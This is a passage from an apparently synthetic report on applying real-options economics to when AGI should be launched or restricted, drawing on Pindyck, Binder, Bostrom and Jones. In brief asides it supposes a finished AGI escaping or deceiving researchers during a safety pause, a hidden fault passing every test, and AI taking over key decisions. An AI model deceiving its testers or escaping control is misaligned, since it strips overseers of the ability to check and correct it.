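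The extra gain from waiting comes entirely from the bad outcome getting worse. If only the good outcome improves, from 200 to 240, both plans gain 20 and the advantage of waiting is unchanged. If only the bad outcome worsens, from 60 to 20, going ahead now loses value but waiting does not. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calls this the "bad-news principle" and credits it to Bernanke.

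The principle matters a great deal for a technology whose worst outcome is far more harmful than its best outcome is beneficial. But it applies only to uncertainty that shrinks while it is still possible to refuse the technology.

### When the option can vanish

Unlike a financial option, a chance to use a technology has no known expiry date, because a war or another disaster could destroy it at any time. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that the chance disappears at random at a rate of 10 per cent a year and leaves the holder with nothing. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that a random catastrophe that permanently ends all welfare works like a higher discount rate. The last term in the formula for b therefore becomes 2(r + 0.10)/σ².

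At 20 per cent volatility, this lowers the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.5 times the cost, by this report's own calculation. At 40 per cent, the threshold falls from about 3.7 to 2.1. A risk that can take the opportunity away is therefore a reason to accept a less attractive project, but not one that barely breaks even.

The calculation covers a government that loses the technology, but not one that loses the ability to refuse it because someone else launches first. That government is not left with nothing, since it has to live with whatever the rival has launched. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race but does not price the option to wait, which it leaves to future research.

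### Where the comparison breaks down

A trader can copy a financial option's payoffs by holding some of the shares, borrowing money and adjusting both as the share price moves. The option has to cost the same as the copy, or traders could make a riskless profit from the difference, so its price does not depend on anyone's opinion of the share. Nobody can build such a copy for a technology like AGI, because no traded asset rises and falls with the chance that the technology goes well.

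A firm can still use the threshold rule by choosing its own discount rate, as Dixit and colleagues do, but the answer then depends on the firm's judgement and perhaps on its attitude to risk. According to Henderson's *Valuing Real Options without a Perfect Spanning Asset* (2004), traded securities can offset only part of the risk in most real projects. This makes the option to invest worth less, and the firm should go ahead sooner, though waiting keeps some value. Henderson's firm is risking its own money, whereas a government that dislikes the risk of catastrophe has a reason to go more slowly, because it runs that risk by going ahead.

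An option buyer can lose no more than the price paid. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, treats a choice as an option only if the downside is limited, the right to act is credible, and there is a real choice later on. A society that is still waiting meets the first condition, since it has given up only what was needed to keep the choice open. Once it goes ahead with a technology that could end civilisation, its downside is no longer limited. The loss would also fall on people who had no say in the decision and on the generations that would have followed them.

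Investors can spread their money over many options and expect the gains on some to cover the losses on others. The more options they hold, the more predictable their average return becomes. Humanity cannot spread existential risks in this way, because a single catastrophe would end the series, and each additional gamble makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose twenty technologies arrive one after another, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each might look worthwhile by itself, as the technology in the running example does, but the chance of surviving all twenty is only about 36 per cent.

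A share price moves whether or not the option holder buys, so the holder can learn by watching. But much of what people want to know about a technology may come only from using it, as in Gans's model. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that research on regulating technology had treated learning by waiting and learning by doing separately, whereas most options models include only learning by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* includes both by letting a firm deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. It describes an "AI waiting paradox" in which the prospect of better AI next year makes AI more valuable to the firm but makes deploying it today less attractive. The paradox disappears if a system installed now would receive most of the later improvements, or if the firm would learn enough by using it.

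Finally, the formula requires V and I to be in the same units, and people may never agree on a finite value for the loss of humanity's future. Treating the loss as infinite does not solve this, because it would rule out any course that carried some chance of catastrophe, which could include declining as well as going ahead. A planner could instead choose whichever course makes an existential catastrophe less likely. In Baum's AGI example, that would mean taking the gamble, because extinction was more likely without it. The planner would then not need the options formula, but would still need a way to weigh ordinary benefits against very small differences in risk.

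The reasons for waiting apply despite most of these differences. An irreversible step still warrants a wider margin than a reversible one if people can learn more before taking it. But no one can calculate that margin from market prices, so a threshold of 2.0 or 3.7 is illustrative and cannot serve as a safety standard.

### A model of when to launch AGI

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, apply options theory to a firm or government agency that is trying to invent AGI. At any moment it can launch what it has, continue its research or give up. They think the usual assumption of smooth random movement suits AI badly, because its prospects have tended to jump. The critical Lighthill report ended a boom in Britain in 1973, and disappointment with costly expert systems ended another boom in the late 1980s. Advances in deep learning around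 2006 then revived the field. In the model, breakthroughs and backlashes therefore raise or lower the profit available from a launch suddenly and at random, and profit after the launch jumps in the same way.

The developer launches when this profit reaches a threshold that contains the same multiple as before, b/(b − 1). The expected wait is finite only if upward jumps outweigh downward ones on average, given both their size and frequency.

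In the standard formula, more volatility always raises the threshold, but Gries and Naudé find that larger or more frequent jumps have a "generally ambiguous" effect. More frequent jumps change the average trend as well as the uncertainty, so the developer may launch earlier if breakthroughs dominate. They also note that good enough commercial prospects could lead a developer to launch an imperfect prototype that still has safety risks.

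They conclude that developing AGI would take too much time and money for most private entrepreneurs. If anyone succeeds, they expect it to be a government, such as the US or Chinese government, or a very large firm, such as Google or Alibaba. They see an advantage in this because having few developers may make it easier to avoid an arms race. Governments could also threaten to take the profits from any system launched before it was good enough.

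The model supports these conclusions only weakly. Gries and Naudé do not estimate what AGI would cost, so the conclusion that it would be too expensive for most firms is a judgement rather than a calculated result. They also subtract all past research spending from the value of a launch, although the developer cannot recover that money by holding back. A developer that ignored money already spent would launch sooner than the model predicts. Most importantly for this report, the model values AGI by the developer's profit, so a launch that killed everyone would count as no worse than one that attracted no customers. The model therefore cannot show when a firm should launch, though it can help predict when a firm would want to.

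### Turning the comparison round

The same theory can support waiting before restricting a technology. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option". They can act now, or wait until they know more and keep the authority to act later. He thinks it is often better to wait and see where problems arise, because legislators who hurry to keep pace with AI may lock in bad rules.

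Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and notes that agencies can already protect consumers and recall products. He concedes that uncertainty about future rules is costly for businesses. He thinks speculative risks call for federal action instead of hurried state laws, and that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention.

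His argument is strongest for harms that people can notice and repair, such as unfair decisions by a lending algorithm. For those, a bad law may well be harder to undo than the problem it addresses. The argument is weak for existential risk, because detecting a danger helps only if somebody can still prevent it, and preparing to do so may require new legal powers before the danger is certain. A law that lets an agency halt a launch can give the government more choices later, even though passing it gives up the option to wait before legislating.

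Regulators can also lose their option by waiting. *Both eyes open* (2023), a model of markets in AI regulation, describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know little about a technology's risks until it is entrenched, and by then it is hard to control. If regulators may lose their power this way, Rinehart's own reasoning favours acting on weaker evidence, just as the random loss of an option lowered the threshold in the earlier calculation.

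### When both choices are hard to reverse

Environmental economists have studied this conflict for decades, because both pollution and the measures against it can be hard to undo. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get its money back if the smoke turns out to be fairly harmless. Pindyck calls such spending a sunk cost, and the lasting damage that a policy prevents a "sunk benefit". Sunk costs are a reason to delay the policy and sunk benefits are a reason to adopt it early, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both.

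Pindyck's 1998 model shows how the two interact. In it, a pollutant builds up and decays slowly, and the harm from each unit varies at random. The government can end emissions by paying a cost it cannot recover. It should do so only when the harm reaches the ordinary break-even level multiplied by a factor like the one in the investment rule. With a 4 per cent interest rate, 20 per cent volatility and no trend in the harm, this factor is again 2.0 by this report's calculation.

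By the same reasoning, a developer should wait until a technology's benefits are twice its costs, and a regulator should wait until the harm is twice what would otherwise justify a restriction. Both rules favour whatever happens if nobody acts, which is continued pollution for the regulator and no launch for the developer.

In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty always delays the policy, because the policy commits society to paying for lower emissions far into the future, while another month of inaction adds only a month of pollution. The reverse may be true of a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe. Launching it could determine humanity's future at once, while a one-year moratorium gives up one year of benefits. Pindyck's result supports delaying whichever step commits society to more, which here may be the launch. He also acknowledges that treating all policy costs as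 unrecoverable may be extreme.

A temporary restriction can still become permanent. In an early abstract of *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims lists "political inflexibility" and sunk costs as reasons a policy may be hard to reverse. In the published version, Sims and Finnoff (2016) report that such economic irreversibility often matters more than irreversible damage, and they re-examine that result for cases with a tipping point, a level at which the damage becomes irreversible.

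In studies of climate change, the case for waiting depends heavily on whether catastrophe is possible. Pindyck's 2006 survey concludes that in models without catastrophic damage, it is generally better to wait before making costly cuts in emissions. In models with catastrophes, earlier and stricter cuts can be better, but only if emissions strongly affect the chance of catastrophe. He cites a model by Clarke and Reed in which the yearly chance of catastrophe is the same however much people pollute, so they should pollute more now because restraint would not protect them. If the chance rises steeply with pollution, they should pollute less. In another model, by Tsur and Zemel, pollution triggers a disaster at some unknown level, and the best policy is very cautious. Pindyck offers no general rule, and notes that researchers had mostly assumed the catastrophes in these models instead of estimating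 them from evidence.

A planner therefore has to weigh the risk of launching the technology and then learning that it is dangerous against the risk of restricting it, learning that it is safe, and being unable to lift the restriction. In the running example, waiting for the test raised the expected value from 45 to 75.5. If waiting has no other downside, a restriction is worthwhile as long as the chance that it can never be lifted is below about 40 per cent. This assumes that being stuck without the technology is worth 0, the same as carrying on as before. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom that permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe should accept only a much smaller chance.

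A restriction with an end date is less likely to become permanent than one that every member of a treaty must agree to repeal. But if a restriction is easier to lift, developers may get it lifted before anyone has learned whether the technology is safe.

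## How long should a single planner wait?

A planner who delays a technology until it is safe enough must decide how safe that is. Writers who have calculated the best time to stop waiting give answers ranging from now to many decades away, partly because they count different people.

### The case for a very long wait

Waiting can lower transition risk, the one-time danger of making a change such as launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). But it adds to state risk, which accumulates with every year spent in some condition, such as living in a world with nuclear weapons.

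In 2003 Bostrom considered this trade from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and he estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for over ten trillion human lives, which he called "astronomical waste". He still concluded that the chance of settling them at all matters far more than the date, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion years.

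That figure assumes that humanity has a good chance of lasting that long. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, points out that high existential risk makes later centuries worth less, because people may not survive to see them. If the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years. By the same arithmetic, cutting risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of only about ten years. Reducing risk becomes overwhelmingly valuable again if the future improves quickly and people can eliminate most later risks.

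### A rule for when to stop

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a minimalist model that Binder published in 2021. Binder's planner cares only about the chance that humanity reaches a safe and flourishing future. Until the launch, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, *h*. The launch either succeeds, which ends all existential risk, or kills everyone. The chance that it kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. If the planner launches at time *t*, the chance of a good outcome is:

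W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Write *p* for the risk that remains at any moment. Waiting slightly longer improves the odds of a successful launch at the rate *rp*. It also exposes humanity to the background risk, which matters only to the extent that the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *h*(1 − *p*). The planner should stop waiting when the two are equal, which happens when:

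p* = h/(h + r)

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, the planner should launch when the launch risk has fallen to just under 1 per cent. The acceptable launch risk is higher if the background risk is higher, or if research is slower, because each year of waiting then achieves less.

The planner in this model always launches eventually, however dangerous the technology. A constant background risk makes extinction certain in the long run, so even a poor gamble is better than waiting forever. This conclusion fails if humanity could make itself safe by other means, because the background risk *h* would then fall over time.

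Binder notes that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so they would use a larger *h*. A government that put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent would launch at a risk of about 9 per cent, roughly nine times what the rule allows for humanity. He worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, by making the technology safe enough for such a government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else. In the model, though, that government would have launched soon anyway. Keeping the technique secret would help only if somebody used the extra time to stop the launch or make it safer.

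### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing if it went well.

His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when:

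(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the limit at 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those years are twice as good as life now. The 97 per cent figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the limit falls to about 44 per cent, by this report's calculation.

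Nor does the 97 per cent figure mean that a planner should launch at such a risk when waiting would reduce it. Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). With p₀ and *r* as before, the launch date that gives living people the most expected years is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) ]

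If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the planner should launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. During that year, 2.5 per cent of people die and lose an even chance of a very long life, a loss of about 1.25 points. Waiting is therefore clearly worthwhile at first. As the risk falls, each further year of waiting reduces it by less, and the people who die in that year lose a better chance of a very long life. The gain and loss balance after about 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19 per cent.

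### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

In Bostrom's model, the best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. With a 50 per cent initial risk, the best wait is about a year if research cuts the risk by 99 per cent a year, because almost all the danger has gone by then. The best wait rises to 3.9 years at 50 per cent a year and 9.4 years at 10 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the planner should launch at once, because a year's research would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, less than the 1.25 points lost by waiting.

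A very high initial risk can still justify a long wait when progress is slow. With a 95 per cent initial risk and progress of 1 per cent a year, the formula gives about 31 years. (The published table prints 14.3 years, which is the correct figure for an 80 per cent risk.)

Bostrom then adds complications to the central case, in which a 50 per cent risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Each changes the wait by a few years. Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year lengthens it from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1 years. Bostrom also tries a moderate aversion to risk, since most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. This raises the 6.7 years to 8.4.

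Individuals can differ widely from the average. In the central case without these complications, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait only about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years (this report calculated both figures from Bostrom's formula). Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

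### The same danger on two views

Binder's rule and Bostrom's formula can take the same initial risk and rate of progress as inputs. The table below, calculated for this report, assumes an initial risk of 50 per cent falling by 10 per cent a year, and an illustrative background risk of human extinction of 0.1 per cent a year.

| | Launch now | Bostrom's formula | Impersonal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
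| Wait | None | 9.4 years | About 38 years |
| Risk at launch | 50% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Chance that humanity comes through | 50% | 81% | 95% |
| Expected remaining years for people now alive | 700 | About 910 | About 565 |

Both planners gain from being able to delay. In Bostrom's model, the option to delay raises the expected remaining life of someone alive today by about 210 years, and under the impersonal rule it raises humanity's chance of survival by 45 percentage points. But each planner's best date is worse by the other's standard. A 38-year wait leaves people now alive worse off on average than an immediate launch, since about 61 per cent of them would die before it. A 9.4-year wait lowers humanity's chance of survival by 14 percentage points compared with the 38-year wait.

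If the initial risk is 20 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 8 months and the impersonal rule gives about 29 years.

The two rules have a similar form. When success brings a very long life, Bostrom's planner launches at a risk close to m₀/(m₀ + r), which is Binder's formula with the yearly chance that a person dies (2.5 per cent) in place of the yearly chance that humanity dies out. The chance that humanity dies out is only a guess, and the wait under the impersonal rule depends heavily on it. At 1 per cent a year the wait falls from 38 to about 17 years, and at 0.01 per cent it rises to almost 60.

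### Pausing once the technology exists

We have so far assumed that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers had built an AGI, because researchers could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He therefore splits the wait into the time until AGI is technically ready and a deliberate pause before wide deployment.

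In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 per cent a year for the next full year. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half, and many of the best pauses end exactly then. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system is ready, the planner should pause for 1.3 years if the risk today is 50 per cent, or about nine months if it is 20 per cent.

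If the planner can also speed up the development of AGI, it often should. In the same scenario with a 50 per cent risk, the best plan is to skip the five years, build AGI at once, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The planner gives up five years of slow safety progress but reaches the period of fast progress sooner.

This advice relies on some strong assumptions. The model assumes that a catastrophe can only happen at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished AGI for more than a year. If the system could escape or deceive them before deployment, the pause would be dangerous, and there would be much less reason to hurry towards it. The model also assumes that the burst of safety progress is just as large after a rushed development as after a slow one. But researchers who had spent the five years learning how to test such systems might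 make far more progress during the pause.

What people lose by waiting could change too. Bostrom thinks the world might become more dangerous as AGI approaches, for instance if weaker systems help people make biological weapons, which would shorten the best pause. A breakthrough against ageing without AGI would lengthen it. Suppose AGI is ready now with a 50 per cent risk, and safety work improves only slowly after the initial burst. The best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rate. If medicine had already cut the death rate to the level Bostrom expects from a successful AGI, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3. Medical research can therefore make the ability to delay more valuable, because people lose less by delaying.

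### Letting tests set the date

In Bostrom's last model, the planner follows a policy, a rule for deciding whether to launch or keep waiting given the evidence so far. A planner that instead fixed a launch date in advance would ignore whatever it learned in the meantime.

The planner does not know how dangerous the finished system is. The risk of catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and the planner starts by treating these as equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk as before, and researchers test the system each time the work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk.

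At the start, the average of the seven risks is 50 per cent. By this report's calculation, a test then would lower the planner's estimate to about 20 per cent if the system passed and raise it to about 80 per cent if it failed. The planner launches early after several passes and keeps working after several failures.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the planner's wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. With tests, the average wait rises to about 5 years and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The planner does better by its own standard in both cases, but the gains are small, at most 3.6 per cent. Bostrom attributes this to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive.

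It is optimistic to assume that test results are independent, so that a dangerous system that passes one test will probably fail a later one. A real system with a hidden fault might pass every test of the same kind, and a long run of passes would then reassure the planner far more than it should. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Wealth instead of longer lives

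Bostrom's planner takes large risks because success brings a much longer life. If success mainly makes people richer, the planner should be more cautious. The economist Charles Jones studied this version in a 2024 paper. Houlden (2024) describes its simplest case in *The AI dilemma*, a summary for non-economists. People can switch on an AI that raises economic growth but carries a risk of extinction each year it runs. They decide beforehand how long to leave it on, and growth stops when they switch it off.

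The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. This report calculated the following figures using a simplified form of that set-up, which multiplies the chance of survival by the value of life at the final living standard. It assumes that the AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing (logarithmic utility), people should leave the AI on for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time and, if they survived, would be about 55 times richer. If the value of extra income falls off somewhat faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, they should switch the AI off after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

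The difference comes from the ceiling on how much wealth can improve life. In the second case, even limitless wealth would make life only one-sixth better than it is now, so no amount of growth could justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. This limit does not apply to longer life in the same way, since a person can enjoy a second century as much as the first. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner tolerates much more risk once AI also reduces mortality.

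Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and how much it would pay to remove that risk. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal even when catastrophe is unlikely. If it cannot eliminate the risk, it may prefer not to develop the technology at all. That preference can change if wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, though the planner would still pay heavily for safety.

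Growiec and Prettner break down p(doom), the common shorthand for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe, into four steps. Let p₁ be the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives within some period, and p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. Let p₃ be the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ the chance that goals which were good at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then:

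p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, p(doom) is about 19 per cent. It is almost the same, 20 per cent, if the AI is certain to arrive and has a 30 per cent chance of taking over, a 30 per cent chance of having bad goals and a 50 per cent chance of going wrong later. In the first case there is an even chance that such AI does not arrive in the period, so two people can agree on p(doom) and still expect very different futures. Growiec and Prettner chose the values themselves because they knew of no expert estimates of the separate steps.

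Binder's and Bostrom's timing models both assume that a launch either fails at once or succeeds for good. If a system can turn dangerous decades after a launch that seemed to go well, the planner has to count that later danger as part of the launch risk, and pre-launch tests are less likely to reveal it.

### Does slower growth make humanity safer?

In the models above, the planner delays one technology while research makes it safer. Slowing technological progress in general is a different policy, and it might not reduce the total risk.

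Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, and later with the economist Philip Trammell, that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Existential risk could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern known as the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

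If the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the period lasts 100 years at the current pace. The total risk is then about 9.5 per cent. At twice the pace, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 4.9 per cent. If progress stopped halfway, humanity would stay in danger indefinitely.

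Transition risk, by contrast, arises when people first use an invention. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that ten inventions each carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at that point. The total risk is about 9.6 per cent whether the inventions take 50 years or 100. If hurrying raised the chance to 1.5 per cent each, the total would be about 14 per cent, and a slower pace would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress would probably lower the cumulative risk or leave it unchanged, provided that policy responds to the danger as well as it can.

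That proviso is hard to meet, and a planner can accept the argument and still delay a particular technology. Delaying AGI while medicine, safety research and general prosperity keep advancing lowers the transition risk without stopping the growth that is supposed to end the perils. Delaying AGI and stopping growth differ less if, as Bostrom expects, much of the safety progress depends on having advanced AI to study.

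### Objections to Bostrom's models

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects that it leaves out future people, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and that it measures what is good for people by the length and quality of their lives while mostly ignoring what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI for a chance of living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and says that Bostrom doesn't address the question of consent.

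Critics made similar points when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for relatives. A grandparent may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thought the two roughly cancel out. He accepted that a wish for the world to continue belongs in an analysis of existential risk that he had left for possible future work. He also thought AI could help people understand the world.

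This answers only part of the objection. Concern for living relatives may cancel out, but the wish for humanity to continue after one's own death counts only in favour of caution, and the model does not account for it.

Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. That does follow from the simplest model, in which anyone with 40 years left who believed they had a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years would take the gamble. If each generation had been offered such a gamble and taken it, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. Bostrom's timing model would weaken this result only for generations that could make the gamble safer by waiting.

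Häggström and Kulveit also accuse Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom says in the paper that the models do not by themselves support any policy, and he lists many ways in which a real pause could backfire. On the forum he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but sees it as one component of a more complex view and thinks it is worth working out what each component implies. Still, the critics have a point about the wording, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without saying that this holds only if future people do not count. Bostrom conceded that readers might quote the paper carelessly.

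His view had changed less than Häggström's shock suggests. In 2003 he had already written that someone who counted only existing people would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, while someone who counted everyone equally should always choose safety.

### Which disagreements are about values?

Safety tests will not settle questions of values, such as whether to count people who do not yet exist, whether a longer life can make up for a risk that someone never agreed to take, and how much to discount the future. People's choices do provide some evidence about how they weigh the future. Bostrom and his critics also disagree about what people actually value, which research could help settle. One commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another replied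 that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change far beyond the lives of today's voters.

How long to wait depends partly on questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them precisely: how dangerous a launch would be now, how fast research lowers that danger, how likely humanity is to die out from other causes, whether superintelligence would extend life to 1,400 years, and whether a launch that goes well at first stays safe.

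How much the planner's values matter also depends on how fast research reduces the risk. With a 50 per cent initial risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, counting future people lengthens the wait by about 28 years. If the risk instead fell by 90 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of 1.7 years and the impersonal rule about 3.1, so counting future people would add less than a year and a half.

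## Would later decision-makers use the option well?

Every planner considered so far has acted on what it learned. In a real delay, the decision passes to whoever is in charge when the delay ends, and they may be wiser or more reckless than the people who began it, or unable to act at all. Most of the writing on this problem is about whether preventing human extinction is worthwhile if the future might be bad, which is a larger choice than whether to launch one technology.

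### The choice to stop later

Suppose humanity may one day settle other planets, and nobody yet knows whether this would spread mostly happiness or mostly suffering. Extinction would rule out settlement permanently, but if humanity survives, it can learn more and still decide against going. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity survives, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or more realistically of having a much smaller population. On this argument, even someone who fears the future should want to prevent extinction, because later generations can keep the future if it is good and call it off otherwise.

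Preventing extinction keeps options open, much as leaving Arrow and Fisher's forest standing does. In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis, Rozendal (2019) accepts most of this comparison, since people are uncertain whether civilisation will do good and extinction is mostly irreversible. But an option has value only if its holder can later choose differently and wants to. Rozendal expects futures that meet both conditions to be good anyway.

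Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, say later generations would have the option not to settle space only if they met three conditions. They would need better values than people have now, or a better understanding of what settling space would be like. They would have to act on moral reasons against strong economic incentives. And they would have to coordinate well enough to stop any group from settling space anyway. People who met all three conditions would probably settle space in a fairly decent way if they settled it at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, which would not want to stop.

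*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* applies the same reply to s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). It quotes Lukas Gloor's claim that leaving moral questions to later generations protects against bad futures "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

### An option in the wrong world

An example with numbers invented for this report shows how much this can matter. Humanity survives into one of two equally likely worlds, one careless and one careful. In the careless world, settling space is worth −100. In the careful world, it has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, and people learn which before deciding whether to go. Staying at home and going extinct are both worth 0.

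| Who can and would stop | Careful world | Careless world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 88 | −100 | −6 |
| People in the careful world only | 90 | −100 | −5 |
| People in both worlds | 90 | 0 | 45 |

If later generations would always choose well, the option adds 51 to the value of survival, bringing it to 45. If only the careful world would choose well, the option adds just 1, and survival is worth −5. Giving people in the careless world even a one-in-five chance of stopping would add another 10, making the value of survival positive.

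The example assumes that how wisely people would use the option is closely correlated with how well things would go without it. The weaker the correlation, the more the option is worth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that good people might discover, after long reflection, that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. They would then want not to settle space, even though they would have settled it kindly. So the option is worth more to someone who is unsure about morality than to someone who doubts that later generations will be altruistic. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option is worth 0.07. Gloor grants that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, though he denies that it is decisive.

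Other critics think even this is too generous. One commenter on the post argued that thoughtful humans in full control might still accept vast suffering in exchange for other gains, or favour harsh retribution. The commenter compared them to an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and first reflects at length on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

None of this is an argument for letting humanity die out. The post recommends spending some effort on making the future better if humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction is probably good, partly because efforts to prevent it also tend to promote peace and coordination.

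### Does the same reply apply to a risky technology?

Another commenter disliked the post's title because readers might read it as an argument against keeping options open in general. The reply carries over to technology, but it is weaker there.

In the running example, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the safety test was worth 30.5. Suppose that two kinds of government are equally likely to be in power when the technology is ready. A careful government has paid for safety research and faces a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a careless one has not and faces an 8 per cent chance. The test is worth 6.2 to the careful government and 54.8 to the careless one, which still averages 30.5. But if the careless government would ignore a failed test, the average gain drops by about nine-tenths, to 3.1, because most of the test's value came from stopping that government from going ahead.

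The link between needing to decline and being unlikely to do so may be weaker here than in the argument about extinction. Declining to settle space on moral grounds takes altruism, since the people who decide might benefit while others suffer, but refusing a technology that would kill everyone takes only self-interest and a correct belief about the danger. A well-run society can also face a very dangerous technology through no fault of its own, and it would then both need to decline the technology and be able to.

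Self-interest is a weak safeguard, though, if those in charge are overconfident or would rather gamble than lose power. The people who might decline a technology in ten years also differ from distant descendants in that people alive now can still influence who they will be and what rules they will work under.

### How a choice can close without extinction

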